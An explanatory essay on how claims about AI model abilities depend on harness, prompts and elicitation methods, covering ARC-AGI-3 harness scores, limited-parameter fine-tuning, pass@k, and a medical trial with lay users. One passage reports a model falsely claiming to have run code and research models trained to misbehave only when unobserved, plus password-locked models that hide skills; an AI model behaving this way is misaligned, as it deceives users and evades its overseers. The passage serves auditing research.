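On the fifth view, every claim of ability needs stated conditions. "The model can do X" is neither true nor false on its own, much as "water boils at 90 degrees" is neither until someone specifies the air pressure. Someone who says that a model succeeds 43% of the time for its current users has stated the conditions.

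The idea comes from work on the word "can" in philosophy and linguistics. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) pointed out that he could speak Finnish in one sense but not in another. His larynx and nervous system made it possible, unlike an ape's, but he had never learned the language, so he told readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter. He concluded that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts, he added, but sometimes not well enough.

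*Contextualism and Ability* gives the principle in roughly this form:

"S can do X" is true in a context if and only if S's doing X is compatible with the facts that people in that context hold fixed.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer published a similar account in 1977, and Harding and Sharadin describe the orthodox analysis as a version of this approach. The orthodox analysis always holds the model fixed and lets all the background conditions vary. On the fifth view, that is only one of the things a speaker might mean by a capability claim.

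Suppose that in 2022 a researcher says text-davinci-002 can do multi-step sums, and the shopkeeper says it can't. The researcher holds only the model fixed, while the shopkeeper also holds fixed the plain request she types. Both are right, and they would stop disagreeing if each named the conditions she had in mind. But naming the conditions wouldn't settle every disagreement. Two researchers could agree that a model gets 95% of sums right with a certain prompt and still dispute whether it is adding or repeating answers from its training, because they differ over what counts as adding.

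Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that compatibility is too weak a test. He takes Lewis to mean logical compatibility. There is no contradiction in supposing that a man who never learned Finnish speaks it, or even that an ape does, so the account seems to imply that both of them can. UNIFORM, the imaginary machine that outputs tokens at random, raises the same problem, because nothing about how it works rules out a correct answer to a sum. The repair is fairly easy for models, since testers already count successes. A complete claim would then look like this:

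Under conditions B, model M succeeds on a share r of tasks of kind T.

Naming the conditions lets us state the famous 2022 result without the word "can": text-davinci-002 solves 78.7% of MultiArith problems when the prompt includes "Let's think step by step" and the model always outputs its top-scoring token.

### The configuration as the thing that has abilities

Engineers have reached a similar conclusion by looking at products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes a question straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If a user asks about a drug interaction, the first service answers at once, while the second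 holds back until it has the missing information. The parameters are identical, so a test of the model alone could not tell the two services apart. In symbols:

behaviour = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's parameters, S is the surrounding software, including prompts, memory and tools, and C is the setting, such as who uses and oversees the system. A test of M alone predicts behaviour only if S and C are fixed or make no difference.

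Vishwarupe and colleagues write about alignment (roughly, whether a system behaves as people want it to), but their argument applies equally to capabilities. A model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so it can't report yesterday's news on its own, but a product that connects it to a search engine can. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises academic publishers for warning authors about models' out-of-date knowledge without drawing this distinction. Lin says it is better to ask whether the particular system looks things up and how anyone checks its claims, and advises people to specify the surrounding software, the tools and the sampling method when describing a capability.

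A small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that a harness doesn't always add the same amount to every model, so a tester can't always measure the model and the harness separately. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four sets of instructions. Two raters, who did not know which instructions had produced which reply, scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it helped a user check it. Instructions to state uncertainties and assumptions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average on the vaguer requests from 0.42 to 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets.

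### Where the model ends

If the whole configuration has the ability, it is less clear what "the model" refers to. Harding and Sharadin use the term for the bare function, but would extend it to include anything that stays fixed across all evaluations. They leave out the hardware, because people don't usually make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. If the software around a model becomes very complex, for instance by chaining together many calls to it, they think it may be better to call the result a new model.

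This rule makes the model's boundary depend on what testers happen to vary, which has some odd results. It puts the tokeniser outside the model because some evaluators have replaced it, even though developers train a model with a particular tokeniser and it would be natural to count it as part of the model. Testers also vary different things. Someone who tests ChatGPT as a customer can't change its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and might reasonably treat it as part of the model, whereas an OpenAI engineer would not. This does no great harm if the boundary is a convention, as Harding and Sharadin think, but people who use the same name for a model need to check that they have drawn the boundary in the same place.

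A product name doesn't always identify the exact model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, mentions in a footnote that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one OpenAI offers to developers.

### What the model can do and what a person can do with it

Claims about what a model can do and claims about what a person can do with it don't imply each other. Harding and Sharadin point out that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using it. They might ask for harmless-looking pieces and join them together. Conversely, a model may be able to do a task that a user can't get done with it because, like Lizzie with her hundred buttons, she doesn't know which prompt would work. The same can happen if the model gives her several answers, one of them right, and she can't tell which.

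A claim about what a person can do with a model must also name conditions about her, such as how skilled she is, how much time she has and whether she can check the output. Deployment-specific ability does not cover these, since it holds fixed what users can't change but still lets a tester look for the best prompt. Researchers have to study people to learn what they can do under these conditions, as some have done in trials with doctors.

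### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the non-profit foundation ARC Prize published two very different scores for one model on the same test. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the player finished 60% of the games.

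ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward the notes it has selected between requests. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

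The importance of these features had become clear two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's researchers, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, examined its attempts at the games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

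ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The table gives the score and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
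| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, so the harness is not the only difference between them. The harnesses are 36 points apart at max effort and 45 at high effort. Effort also matters far more in one harness than in the other. With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max added 45 points, although Astra scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with no reasoning as with the most. ARC Prize uses a single run, so differences of a point or two with the Provider Adapter could be chance. A claim about how much Astra gains from reasoning on this test needs to specify the harness.

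ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one, because every company's model gets the same interface. It also thinks a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The foundation now reports both figures with labels, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

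OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, meaning that the test has almost no room left to show improvement. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and said that the changes did not specifically target this test. The 99.9% is a sound claim about that configuration, but the company's table put it next to 7.8% for Sol, which came from the Standard harness, so the comparison changes both the model and the configuration. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't comparable with ARC Prize's figures for Astra either, because it comes from the public games and theirs come from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

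An ordinary ChatGPT customer probably gets something closer to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, use both retained reasoning and compaction. TNW objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. That is a fair warning to developers who connect their own programs to Astra. They can use the same features, but only if they choose them, and those who rely on older code may end up with something more like the Standard harness. The objection is less fair as a criticism of ChatGPT, because its subscribers buy an assembled system.

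Even so, she doesn't buy the exact system ARC Prize tested. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the output in its evaluations because the system prompt and tools differ. The scores in OpenAI's tables are also the highest at any effort level. And she is unlikely to want a model for playing these games. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

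### Whether anyone can still compare models

A critic could say that this view avoids the question of whether the model has the capability, and that it lets a company defend almost any claim by choosing conditions that suit the claim.

The critic is right that the view doesn't settle whether the bare claim is true, but it isn't clear that this harms anyone. If a buyer knows both of Astra's scores and how the harnesses differ, being told that Astra "really" can play the games wouldn't help her predict how it will perform. A company that has to state its test conditions will also find it harder to choose convenient ones, because other people can repeat the test or point out that the conditions are unusual. A safety tester worried about attackers can make a complete claim too, by naming as her conditions any prompt or harness that an attacker with a certain budget could produce, although that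 claim would be hard to test.

A bigger problem is that nobody can list every condition. Sol's low score depended on a detail of the harness that OpenAI's own researchers had to search for. A tester could describe everything she thought relevant and still leave out the detail that mattered. Publishing the software helps more than describing it, because other people can then look for what she missed. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and model settings, with replays of the games. Its written rules are a less reliable guide to what it did, since they cap each run on the unpublished games at $10,000 and all twelve Astra runs cost more than that.

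A good enough harness can also make comparison difficult by hiding the differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with its product, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the vendor's own figure is right, Opus 5 and Astra are practically equal in their best harnesses, even though Astra leads by more than 30 points under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

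A harness can also contain its builder's knowledge of the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or include knowledge of its format. He allows general settings available to every developer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that companies may then compete on unequal terms, but finds this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

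Another solution is to standardise the harness as well as the questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues, writing in May 2026, consider the objection that only tests with fixed inputs are cheap and repeatable enough to compare models from different companies. They reply that researchers have put comparability ahead of measuring the right thing, and that they can have more of both by agreeing on a few fixed harnesses. They suggest four:

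- The model answers immediately.
- It first asks about anything unclear in the request.
- It proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve or change it.
- It answers, and also gives its uncertainties, its assumptions and ways to check the result.

In the full study they propose, each participant would use all four versions, in varying order, on tasks with unstated requirements, such as planning a trip for someone with a dietary restriction that nobody has mentioned. The researchers would record whether the result met those requirements, whether the user or the system noticed mistakes, and how closely participants' trust followed the actual error rate. The experiment with three models was a first trial of the idea that involved no users and covered only part of this plan.

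Even a fixed harness can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of other models. According to The Decoder, the dispute over Sol was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. The instructions that transformed Opus 4.7's replies but did nothing for GPT-4o are another reason not to trust a ranking from a single harness. A tester who uses several can see whether the ranking holds. If one model does better in all of them, a buyer can reasonably call it better for that kind of task without naming a harness. If the ranking changes, she needs to know which harness is most like the one she will use.

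## Where drawing out an ability ends and supplying it begins

Suppose a tester asks a model to convert 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it fails. She adds "multiply by nine, divide by five and add 32" to the prompt, and it correctly answers 86. Her prompt contained the whole method, so the success shows that the model can follow instructions and do arithmetic, but not that it knew how to convert temperatures. If she had added only "Think carefully", a correct answer would be better evidence that it knew how, since those words contain nothing about temperature.

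The orthodox analysis needs a way to distinguish drawing out an ability from supplying it. If the background conditions can include the method for doing a task, a model that follows instructions well counts as able to do almost anything that someone can explain to it. People who look for a capacity inside the model have the same problem, because retraining may build the structure they hoped to find. The distinction matters less to people who measure success across ordinary requests, since they only want to know how often users get right answers.

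### From rewording to full training

The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how much they add.

| Method | What the tester adds | What she may be supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A few words | A hint, or the method itself |
| Worked examples | Usually a handful of solved problems | A pattern to copy |
| Tools | A calculator, a search engine or another program | Part of the work |
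| Many attempts | More chances, and a way to choose among the answers | The judgement of which answer is right |
| Light retraining | Small changes to the parameters | A short rule or a new habit |
| Full training | Changes to any of the parameters, usually from a lot of data | Possibly the whole skill |

Prompting supplies less than retraining only as a rough rule, because a tester can paste an entire grammar book into a prompt, which adds far more than retraining the model on one example. Tools are also hard to place. A model that gets a total right with a calculator has chosen the operation and entered the right numbers, but the calculator did the arithmetic.

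Some testers don't need to distinguish between drawing out an ability and supplying it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, includes access to tools among the ways to enhance a model in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It wants to uncover "the full range of what models can be used to achieve", which includes what an attacker could do by giving the model a tool such as a calculator.

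For anyone who needs to tell whether a method drew out an ability or supplied it, the results of the most powerful methods are the hardest to interpret, and sometimes nothing weaker works. *The Elicitation Game* uses password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues to compare prompting, changes to a model's activations and fine-tuning. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought the skill out. The researchers knew the skill was already there because they had hidden it, but a tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model doesn't have that assurance.

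### Retraining a hundred parameters

One solution is to limit how much the retraining can add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, chose a few of a model's parameters at random and let training change only those. They compared the result with two other versions of the model: one that had only its original training, called pretraining, and one after fine-tuning without the limit. The gap is the difference in performance between those two versions, so with k trained parameters:

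share of gap recovered = (score with k parameters − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the two models scored 20% and 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 50%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and this held across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

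One hundred parameters are unlikely to contain a complicated skill. At 16 bits each, they hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little space to explain how to solve school mathematics problems, but enough for a prompt like "Let's think step by step", which takes 24 characters.

This is good evidence that much of what fine-tuning appears to teach was already in the model, but it has limits. "Up to half" describes the best results. Some of the gap may also have little to do with skill, because a pretrained model may give a correct answer in a form that the marking program rejects, and a small change could fix that. Some skills are also short enough that 100 parameters might supply them to a model that had never been trained on them. The rule for converting temperatures, for example, fits easily into 200 characters.

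A small change can also be hard to find. A password of ten random lower-case letters contains only 47 bits of information, but there are 141 trillion possibilities to try. Likewise, training may need many examples and a lot of computation to find the right values for 100 parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that an ability is easy to draw out just because the change required is small.

### Counting the bits

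Some of the same researchers have also worked out how to measure the information a model gains from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, and after each one they both train their copies on it. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. An answer with a probability near 1 takes almost no bits, and one with a probability of a quarter takes two.

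The excess description length, or EDL, is the cost of sending all n answers minus what n new answers would cost once training is over:

EDL = Σᵢ (cost of answer i just before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models both start by guessing on four-option questions, so that each answer takes two bits to encode. If one of them answers almost perfectly after eight examples, its EDL is about 16 bits. If the number of bits per answer for the other falls steadily from two to zero over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 1,000 bits. Their scores were identical before training, so you couldn't have told them apart with an ordinary test. Training on random answers gives an EDL near zero, because memorising them doesn't help a model predict new ones.

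*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. These experiments are probably the best evidence for the measure, because the researchers didn't have to use it to infer what the model knew.

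A low EDL still isn't proof of elicitation. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a simple rule, and that learning the answer format can produce an early improvement separate from learning the skill.

A model that already has a skill is also hard to distinguish from one that learns it quickly. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the 29 solutions contained the whole skill, the smaller models would probably have gained more from them. But the largest model may have been better at learning from so few examples.

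### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a measure that leaves the model's parameters alone. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt skips the words and inserts such lists directly, and training then adjusts the numbers until the model does the task as well as possible. Nordby defines the "conditional distance" of a behaviour as the fewest soft tokens that bring the model's error down to a chosen level T:

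conditional distance = smallest n for which error with n soft tokens ≤ T

Nordby tried this on small Pythia models. When the 160-million-parameter model had to repeat a one-token string, one soft token cut its error from 23.5 to 0.177, and four brought it almost to zero. One token helped much less with predicting chess moves, cutting the error from 2.40 to 1.66, and the error was still falling slightly between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Even with the best chess prompts, the models rarely produced valid moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant chess ability to bring out, and that the long prompts gradually repurposed other machinery to imitate surface features such as the notation.

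Nordby prefers soft prompts to retraining because changing a model's internal operation might add a capability that no input could have brought out. That is reasonable for estimating what prompts could do, but a tester can also add a lot through the input alone. Each soft token consists of hundreds of numbers, so a prompt of 512 soft tokens contains well over 100,000, compared with the 100 parameters of the retraining experiment. Whether the tester changed the model's parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much she added.

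The measurements are uncertain, since a poorly trained prompt may make a nearby behaviour seem distant. Nordby didn't have the computing power to finish training most of the prompts, and in a maze-like task the two larger models did worse with 64 soft tokens than with 16.

### Comparing with something the model lacks

A count of bits, parameters or soft tokens has no natural cut-off between drawing out an ability and supplying it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing one by making comparisons in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They study what models tend to do more than what they can do, but a tester could apply the same reasoning to abilities.

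One of the models Kane and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this, but found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only a random share of the numbers in the add-on.

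When only 5% of the add-on was trained, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with the whole add-on for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. Training too small a share taught it none of the three. Training the whole add-on taught it all three, so an auditor using unrestricted retraining could not have told which behaviour was there beforehand.

The researchers also trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody was checking the output. One ignored flaws in a user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. The researchers could not distinguish these models from harmless versions using ten kinds of prompt attack, but they could by training 5% of the parameters.

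But slow learning doesn't always mean that a behaviour is absent. When Kane and colleagues tried to teach every model every bad habit, all the models had trouble learning to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had that habit. The researchers haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or detects one that isn't there, and it works only if the auditor already has examples of the behaviour she is looking for.

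### One success in a hundred attempts

Repeated attempts leave both the prompt and the parameters unchanged. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its pass@100 on that question is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

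The 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts helps only someone who can recognise that answer. A programmer can run 100 versions of a function through her tests and keep one that passes. A shopkeeper who asked for the same total 100 times would get, on average, one correct figure and 99 wrong ones, and would have to do the sum herself to find the correct one. The model produces the correct answer, but the user has to supply the knowledge that it is correct.

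*TeachBench* (2026), a test of how well models can teach other models, uses the difference between pass@1 and pass@64 to estimate a student model's latent capability. The best teacher raised its student's pass@1 by 7.63 percentage points. The student was already close to its ceiling when allowed many attempts, so the researchers conclude that teaching mostly unlocked existing potential. This is plausible if the answers are hard to guess. But on four-option questions, random guessing would give a pass@64 of nearly 100%, so a model that only guessed would appear to have a great deal of latent capability.

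### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Pass@k is central to a dispute among researchers over whether the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models gives them new abilities or makes them succeed more often at tasks they could already sometimes do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in 2025, the trained models tended to do better with few attempts and worse with many. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises its chance to 95% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, its pass@1 rises to 57% but its pass@100 falls to 60%. A customer who asks once is much more likely to get a correct answer, although the model can now solve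 fewer of the problems.

Results like these suggest that training concentrates a model's attempts on solutions it could already find. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, because the training rewards correct answers that the model itself produces, so it can't learn from a problem it never solves.

Wang and colleagues argue that training can nevertheless create new abilities, because hard problems consist of easier steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it will solve a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success on each step to 70%, it will solve the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They count a problem as unsolvable for a model if the model fails 128 times in a row, from which they infer a success rate below about 2.3%. They count it as solvable if the rate is at least 12.5%. By these thresholds, which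 are one way to define how reliably a model must succeed, the model has gained an ability.

To test the idea, they invented four kinds of puzzle based on algebra, such as combining the positions of coded rotors or sequences of knitting instructions. They trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single-step puzzles, then tested them on unseen ones with two to five steps. The trained models could solve 22.6% of the problems that the original models had failed 128 times, and their average success rate on the ones they could solve was about 60%. Success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps. But the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single steps they had mastered.

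The experiment is good evidence that training on easy steps can make hard problems solvable in practice. It is weaker evidence that the original models could not solve them. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A critic could therefore argue that Wang and colleagues stopped after too few attempts.

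Much of the dispute is about what to call this change. Wang and colleagues accept that the training may add no new knowledge and that it amplifies skills the model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as drawing out existing abilities, but denies that the effects of such training are "superficial". The shopkeeper would notice if a model went from solving her problem once in 400 attempts to once in six.

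Calling it all elicitation becomes less convincing as the gains add up. In the same example, a ten-step problem goes from one success in about 170,000 attempts to one in 35. That may be often enough for the model to be rewarded for some correct answers, so later training can build on successes that would hardly ever have occurred at the start. Being able to produce those solutions doesn't show that the original model had the ability, since UNIFORM, the machine that picks tokens at random, can produce them too.

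### How searching can manufacture success

A search through many prompts can add information even if none of the prompts contains anything useful. Suppose a tester tries 1,024 prompts on ten yes-or-no questions, and each prompt makes the model guess at random, independently of the others. Any one prompt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring ten out of ten. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 63%

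She may well get a perfect score from a model that knows none of the answers. The knowledge came from the answer key she used to choose the winning prompt. Choosing one of 1,024 prompts can convey up to ten bits, enough to specify ten yes-or-no answers.

A longer test makes this kind of luck less likely. With 100 yes-or-no questions and the same 1,024 prompts, the best score would probably be at least 65, but the chance that any prompt reached 70 would be about 4%. Real prompts are often similar and lead to similar answers, so the best score from 1,000 of them usually gains less from luck than the best of 1,000 independent guesses would.

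Testing the winning prompt on fresh questions exposes this luck because their answers weren't used to choose it. But the tester has to choose the prompt before she sees the new results. If she runs all 1,024 prompts on the fresh questions and again picks the best, she is back to a 63% chance of a perfect score by luck. If the winner fails and she picks another prompt, she needs new questions again. The same rule applies to training, so Nordby measured errors on data that wasn't used to train the soft prompts.

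A tester can't tell whether a prompt supplied the method by trying new questions. A prompt that explains how to convert temperatures will work on new temperatures too, whether or not the model already knew the rule. To check whether the model needed the explanation, the tester could remove the rule and keep the rest of the prompt. She could also give the full prompt to a model that she has good reason to think doesn't know the rule. If that model also succeeds, the success probably comes mostly from the prompt.

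### A boundary with clear cases on either side

The distinction between elicitation and teaching is real, but it is a matter of degree. *Bits That Count* provides the strongest evidence for a sharp boundary because it reports a large difference in information between the two. But typical cases can differ greatly and still have many cases between them, and the other experiments contain some. Performance rose along a curve as researchers trained more parameters, with no single point where elicitation stopped. A model can also have part of a skill. Wang and colleagues' models could do some of the steps but hardly ever solved a whole problem.

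A fixed limit on how much testers can add, such as 20 bits or 100 parameters, would make the boundary sharp but could put some abilities on the wrong side. Teaching the model a simple new rule might take less than the limit, while drawing out a skill that earlier training had thoroughly suppressed might take more. It would be more informative for testers to report what they added, how the model did on new questions, and whether the same method worked on a model that seemed to lack the skill.

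How precisely someone needs to draw this line depends on what they are deciding. A developer deciding whether to release a model's parameters needs to know whether a stranger could draw out a dangerous skill with a few examples or would have to teach it from scratch. The shopkeeper has less reason to care. If a prompt that includes the conversion rule gives her the right temperature every time, it doesn't matter to her that the rule came from the prompt, as long as she has that prompt.

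## Whether ordinary users reach what expert testers reach

Most people who use a language model have never seen the prompts that testers use. Finding out how much this limits what they get from the model requires experiments with people. These can compare people who have a model with similar people who don't, to see whether it helps them, and with the same model working alone, to see how much of its ability they get. A model may help people a good deal while they still fall well short of what it could do.

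### A medical trial with the general public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

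Participants imagined that they had the symptoms at home. One group could talk to GPT-4o for as long as they liked, another to Llama 3, and a third to Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. A response counted as identifying a relevant condition if it named at least one condition in the key. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, with no more than two from any one person.

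They also gave the full scenarios and the questions directly to the models, 60 times for each scenario.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when working alone | Mentions one in conversation with a user | Picks the best course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who had talked to a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final responses. The control group, who worked without a model, did better on this part of the task. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

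People who used a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of responses, which was not significantly different from the control group's result. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models alone averaged only 56.3%, so most of the users' errors would have remained even if every user had received and followed the advice the models gave on their own. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

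### Two places where the ability was lost

Two separate losses account for the result on medical conditions. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but in only about 69% of their conversations with users. This first loss is a failure of elicitation, because the conversations did not bring out what the models could have said. The second is a failure of uptake: users often left a relevant condition out of their final response after the model had mentioned it. Roughly,

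share of responses with a relevant condition ≈ share of conversations that mention one × share of those users who adopt it

or 0.34 ≈ 0.69 × 0.50. The true rate of uptake was probably below 50%, since some users would have thought of a relevant condition themselves.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what fixing each loss would have achieved. If the conversations had gone as well as the direct tests but users had still adopted only half of the relevant suggestions, users would have succeeded about 47% of the time, close to the control group's rate. If the conversations had stayed the same but users had adopted every relevant suggestion, they would have succeeded about 69% of the time. Better prompts alone might therefore have done little more than raise people with a model to the level of people without one.

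The models did better in the direct tests mainly because they had all the facts, so it is also slightly misleading to say that users needed "better prompts". Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. A doctor who heard only half the symptoms might miss the diagnosis too, but doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

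The models made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In an extreme case of sensitivity to wording, two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

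The models' suggestions help explain the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final responses, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have made about 34% correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Two users explained their choice by treating the model like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another user held back a detail and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

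The scoring rule may exaggerate the second loss. Naming one relevant condition was enough, so a user who copied out every condition the model had mentioned would have scored as well as the conversation did, while a user who narrowed the list risked dropping the right answer, even though real patients gain little from a long list. This problem doesn't affect the scores for choosing a course of action, where users of GPT-4o and Command R+ still did significantly worse than those models did alone.

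The trial also differs from real illness. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and a wrong choice could not harm them. Unlike real patients, they had the facts in writing, but a frightened patient might try harder. The scenarios covered common conditions, so results could differ for rare ones.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Before releasing a medical product, a developer could test the model on exam questions or have another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods to see whether they would have predicted the results with people.

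The researchers took 236 questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, that concerned the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually reached the approximate pass mark of 60%, and they nearly always scored higher on these questions than people using them did on the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of people's responses to that scenario were right. The models' scores also had little relation to how people did on different scenarios, so a developer couldn't have predicted people's results by subtracting a fixed amount from the models' scores.

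The simulated patients were language models that received a scenario and had to ask another model for help. Over 300 conversations, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also behaved much more uniformly than people did, either always choosing the right course of action or never choosing it in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How well they named conditions in a scenario did not predict how well people did. How well they chose the course of action predicted people's results only weakly. With GPT-4o, a rise of 10 points in the simulated patients' score went with a rise of about 3 points in people's.

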